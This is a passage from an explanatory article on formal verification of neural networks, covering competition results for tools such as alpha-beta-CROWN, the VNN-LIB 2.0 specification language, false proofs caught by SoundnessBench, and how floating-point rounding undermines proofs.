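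| Lyapunov stability | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Digits sheared by a generator | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| AC power flow | 69 | 63 | 68 | 66 | 40 |
| Remaining useful life | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Taxiing controller compared with linear models | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 21 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |

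The best tools now solve nearly all of these problems, but they do worse at verifying ordinary robustness in larger image classifiers. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100 and 123 of 200 on vision transformers, which are image classifiers that use the same architecture as language models.

This does not mean that robustness is the harder property to verify. The problems in the table have at most about 800 inputs each, and many have fewer than ten, while even a small colour photograph has 3,072. People also tend to propose problems that existing tools have some chance of solving. The power-flow networks, for example, have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters.

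The results also depend on expert tuning, since each team chooses the settings for its own tool, often separately for each group of problems. NeuralSAT, whose developers do not tune it, solved 48 of the power-flow problems. SuperSimple, the basic tool without branching, solved 17, which may be closer to what a newcomer could get with little effort.

### A more expressive specification language

The competition writes its specifications in VNN-LIB, and each one describes a counterexample instead of the desired property. If a tool shows that no input fits the description, it has proved the property. The first version of VNN-LIB had no formally defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read the files. Those programs accepted slightly different versions of the language, and a tool that misreads a specification can give a valid proof of the wrong property.

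Even some simple relations between inputs and outputs could not be specified directly. For example, the taxiing problems compare a controller's output with a linear function of its input. Expressing this comparison required altering the network to copy its inputs to its outputs, where the specification could refer to them.

VNN-LIB 2.0, which its developers released in 2026, has a formal grammar and free programs for reading it in several programming languages. Besides referring to several networks, as described earlier, it can relate inputs to outputs and multiply variables. Monotonicity over a whole range, for example, becomes a search for two inputs with

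$$x \le x' \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) > f(x'),$$

where both outputs come from the same network. The new language would not remove the need for the power-flow workaround, however, because it has no sines.

All groups of problems in the 2026 main track came in both versions of the language. Four groups in the second track, with 50 problems each, came only in the new version.

| Subject | Proved by alpha-beta-CROWN | Refuted by alpha-beta-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck | Solved by PyRAT |
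|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 34 | 16 | 49 | 49 |
| Pairs of collision-avoidance networks | 46 | 4 | 38 | 40 |
| Monotonicity of collision-avoidance networks | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| "Smart turn" network with several kinds of input | 0 | 50 | 50 | – |

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 200, but 120 of its answers were counterexamples. No tool proved anything in the last two groups, so those results show only that the tools can read such specifications and search for violations. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these groups, and the subjects in the table come partly from the groups' file names.

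Some tools are also expanding to new kinds of networks and specifications. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, computes the set of outputs that a network can produce from a set of inputs. Ladner and colleagues list four additions in its latest version, NNV3:

- **Changes to the weights.** The input stays fixed while the network's own parameters vary, as they might when a device stores them with low precision.
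- **Graph neural networks.** Their inputs are values attached to points and the links between them, which suits power grids.
- **Video classifiers.** The input is a sequence of images instead of a single one.
- **Fairness.** A specification might require, for example, that changing only an applicant's sex never changes a loan decision.

None of the published problem descriptions for 2026 involves changed weights, graph networks or fairness, so the competition does not measure how well these additions work. NNV solved 19 of the 69 power-flow problems.

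### False proofs

A sound method can still give wrong answers if its software has a bug. Such bugs are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to most hard problems. If a tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the competition counts the answer as correct.

One remedy is to construct problems with known answers. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN created SoundnessBench, a set of problems with counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. In 2025 all 50 of its specifications were false by design. Alpha-beta-CROWN refuted all of them, but NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18 as proved. Kaulen and colleagues say that any reported proof on this set probably indicates a bug.

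Comparing tools can also expose errors. On the 2025 CIFAR-100 problems, NNV reported proofs for 190 out of 200, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29. These total 219, so their results must conflict on at least 19 problems. This may be because NNV includes a sampling method that its developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees. Another tool, SobolBox, also infers output ranges from samples. Its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound", so its 54 reported proofs on the 2025 power-flow problems should not count as proofs.

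Published research has had similar problems. Wu and colleagues, whose method for sigmoids appeared in the section on learned specifications, reported proofs for 96 of 100 images on one digit classifier. Shi and colleagues later compared their own results with these. A search found counterexamples for eight of the 100 images, so at least four of the reported proofs must be wrong.

Even agreement between tools would not settle every case. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN, and received full marks. The creators of those problems had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and warn that the set may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the competition has no way to check them.

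The official count of incorrect results includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so it does not measure how many proofs were false. The tool Agate had 955 such results, many caused by a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. These mistakes are easy to catch, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once.

### Rounding errors

A proof can also be correct mathematically and still be wrong about the program that runs. Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. Consider

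$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10^8) - 10^8, \qquad x \in [0.6, 1].$$

In exact arithmetic $y = x$, so the specification $y \ge 0.5$ holds. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart, so adding $x$ changes nothing after rounding and the program returns 0 for every input.

Trained networks rarely have such extreme constants, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but these errors can decide cases in which the output is very close to its limit. The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that violated a specification on one computer and satisfied it on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one without any tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it came within 0.000001 of a violation. With the tolerance, SobolBox's incorrect results rose from 55 to 437, and the 30 reported proofs on SoundnessBench received penalties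 instead of points.

Checking counterexamples without a tolerance may reject a real one because of rounding on the organisers' computer, but allowing a tolerance may let a false one count against a correct proof. Under the compromise the organisers chose in 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the input set. If its output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the result cannot invalidate another tool's proof.

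As a result, contradictory answers can both earn points. This appears to have happened in the cruise control group, where alpha-beta-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of the 50 problems, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem had both a reported proof and an accepted counterexample, yet no tool received a penalty.

Rounding can affect the verifier's own calculations too. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for this, but they limit the guarantee to CPU runs. The fastest tools use GPUs, and the description of alpha-beta-CROWN lists 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but gives no guarantee about rounding.

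A safety margin helps if it is larger than any possible rounding error. For example, to show that a power imbalance never exceeds $\tau$, one can prove a slightly lower limit. This does not work for monotonicity or for Lyapunov conditions at the resting point, because they hold with no margin. Rounding may therefore cause a monotonic network to produce tiny decreases when it runs, although these are usually harmless.

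Bugs in verifiers need a different remedy. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for these tools. Dual variables already provide such a proof for a single bound, which can be checked with exact arithmetic if necessary. A branch-and-bound proof needs one for every piece of the input set, and a check that the pieces cover the whole set. For the quadrotor with lidar, that would mean checking up to 2.7 billion pieces.
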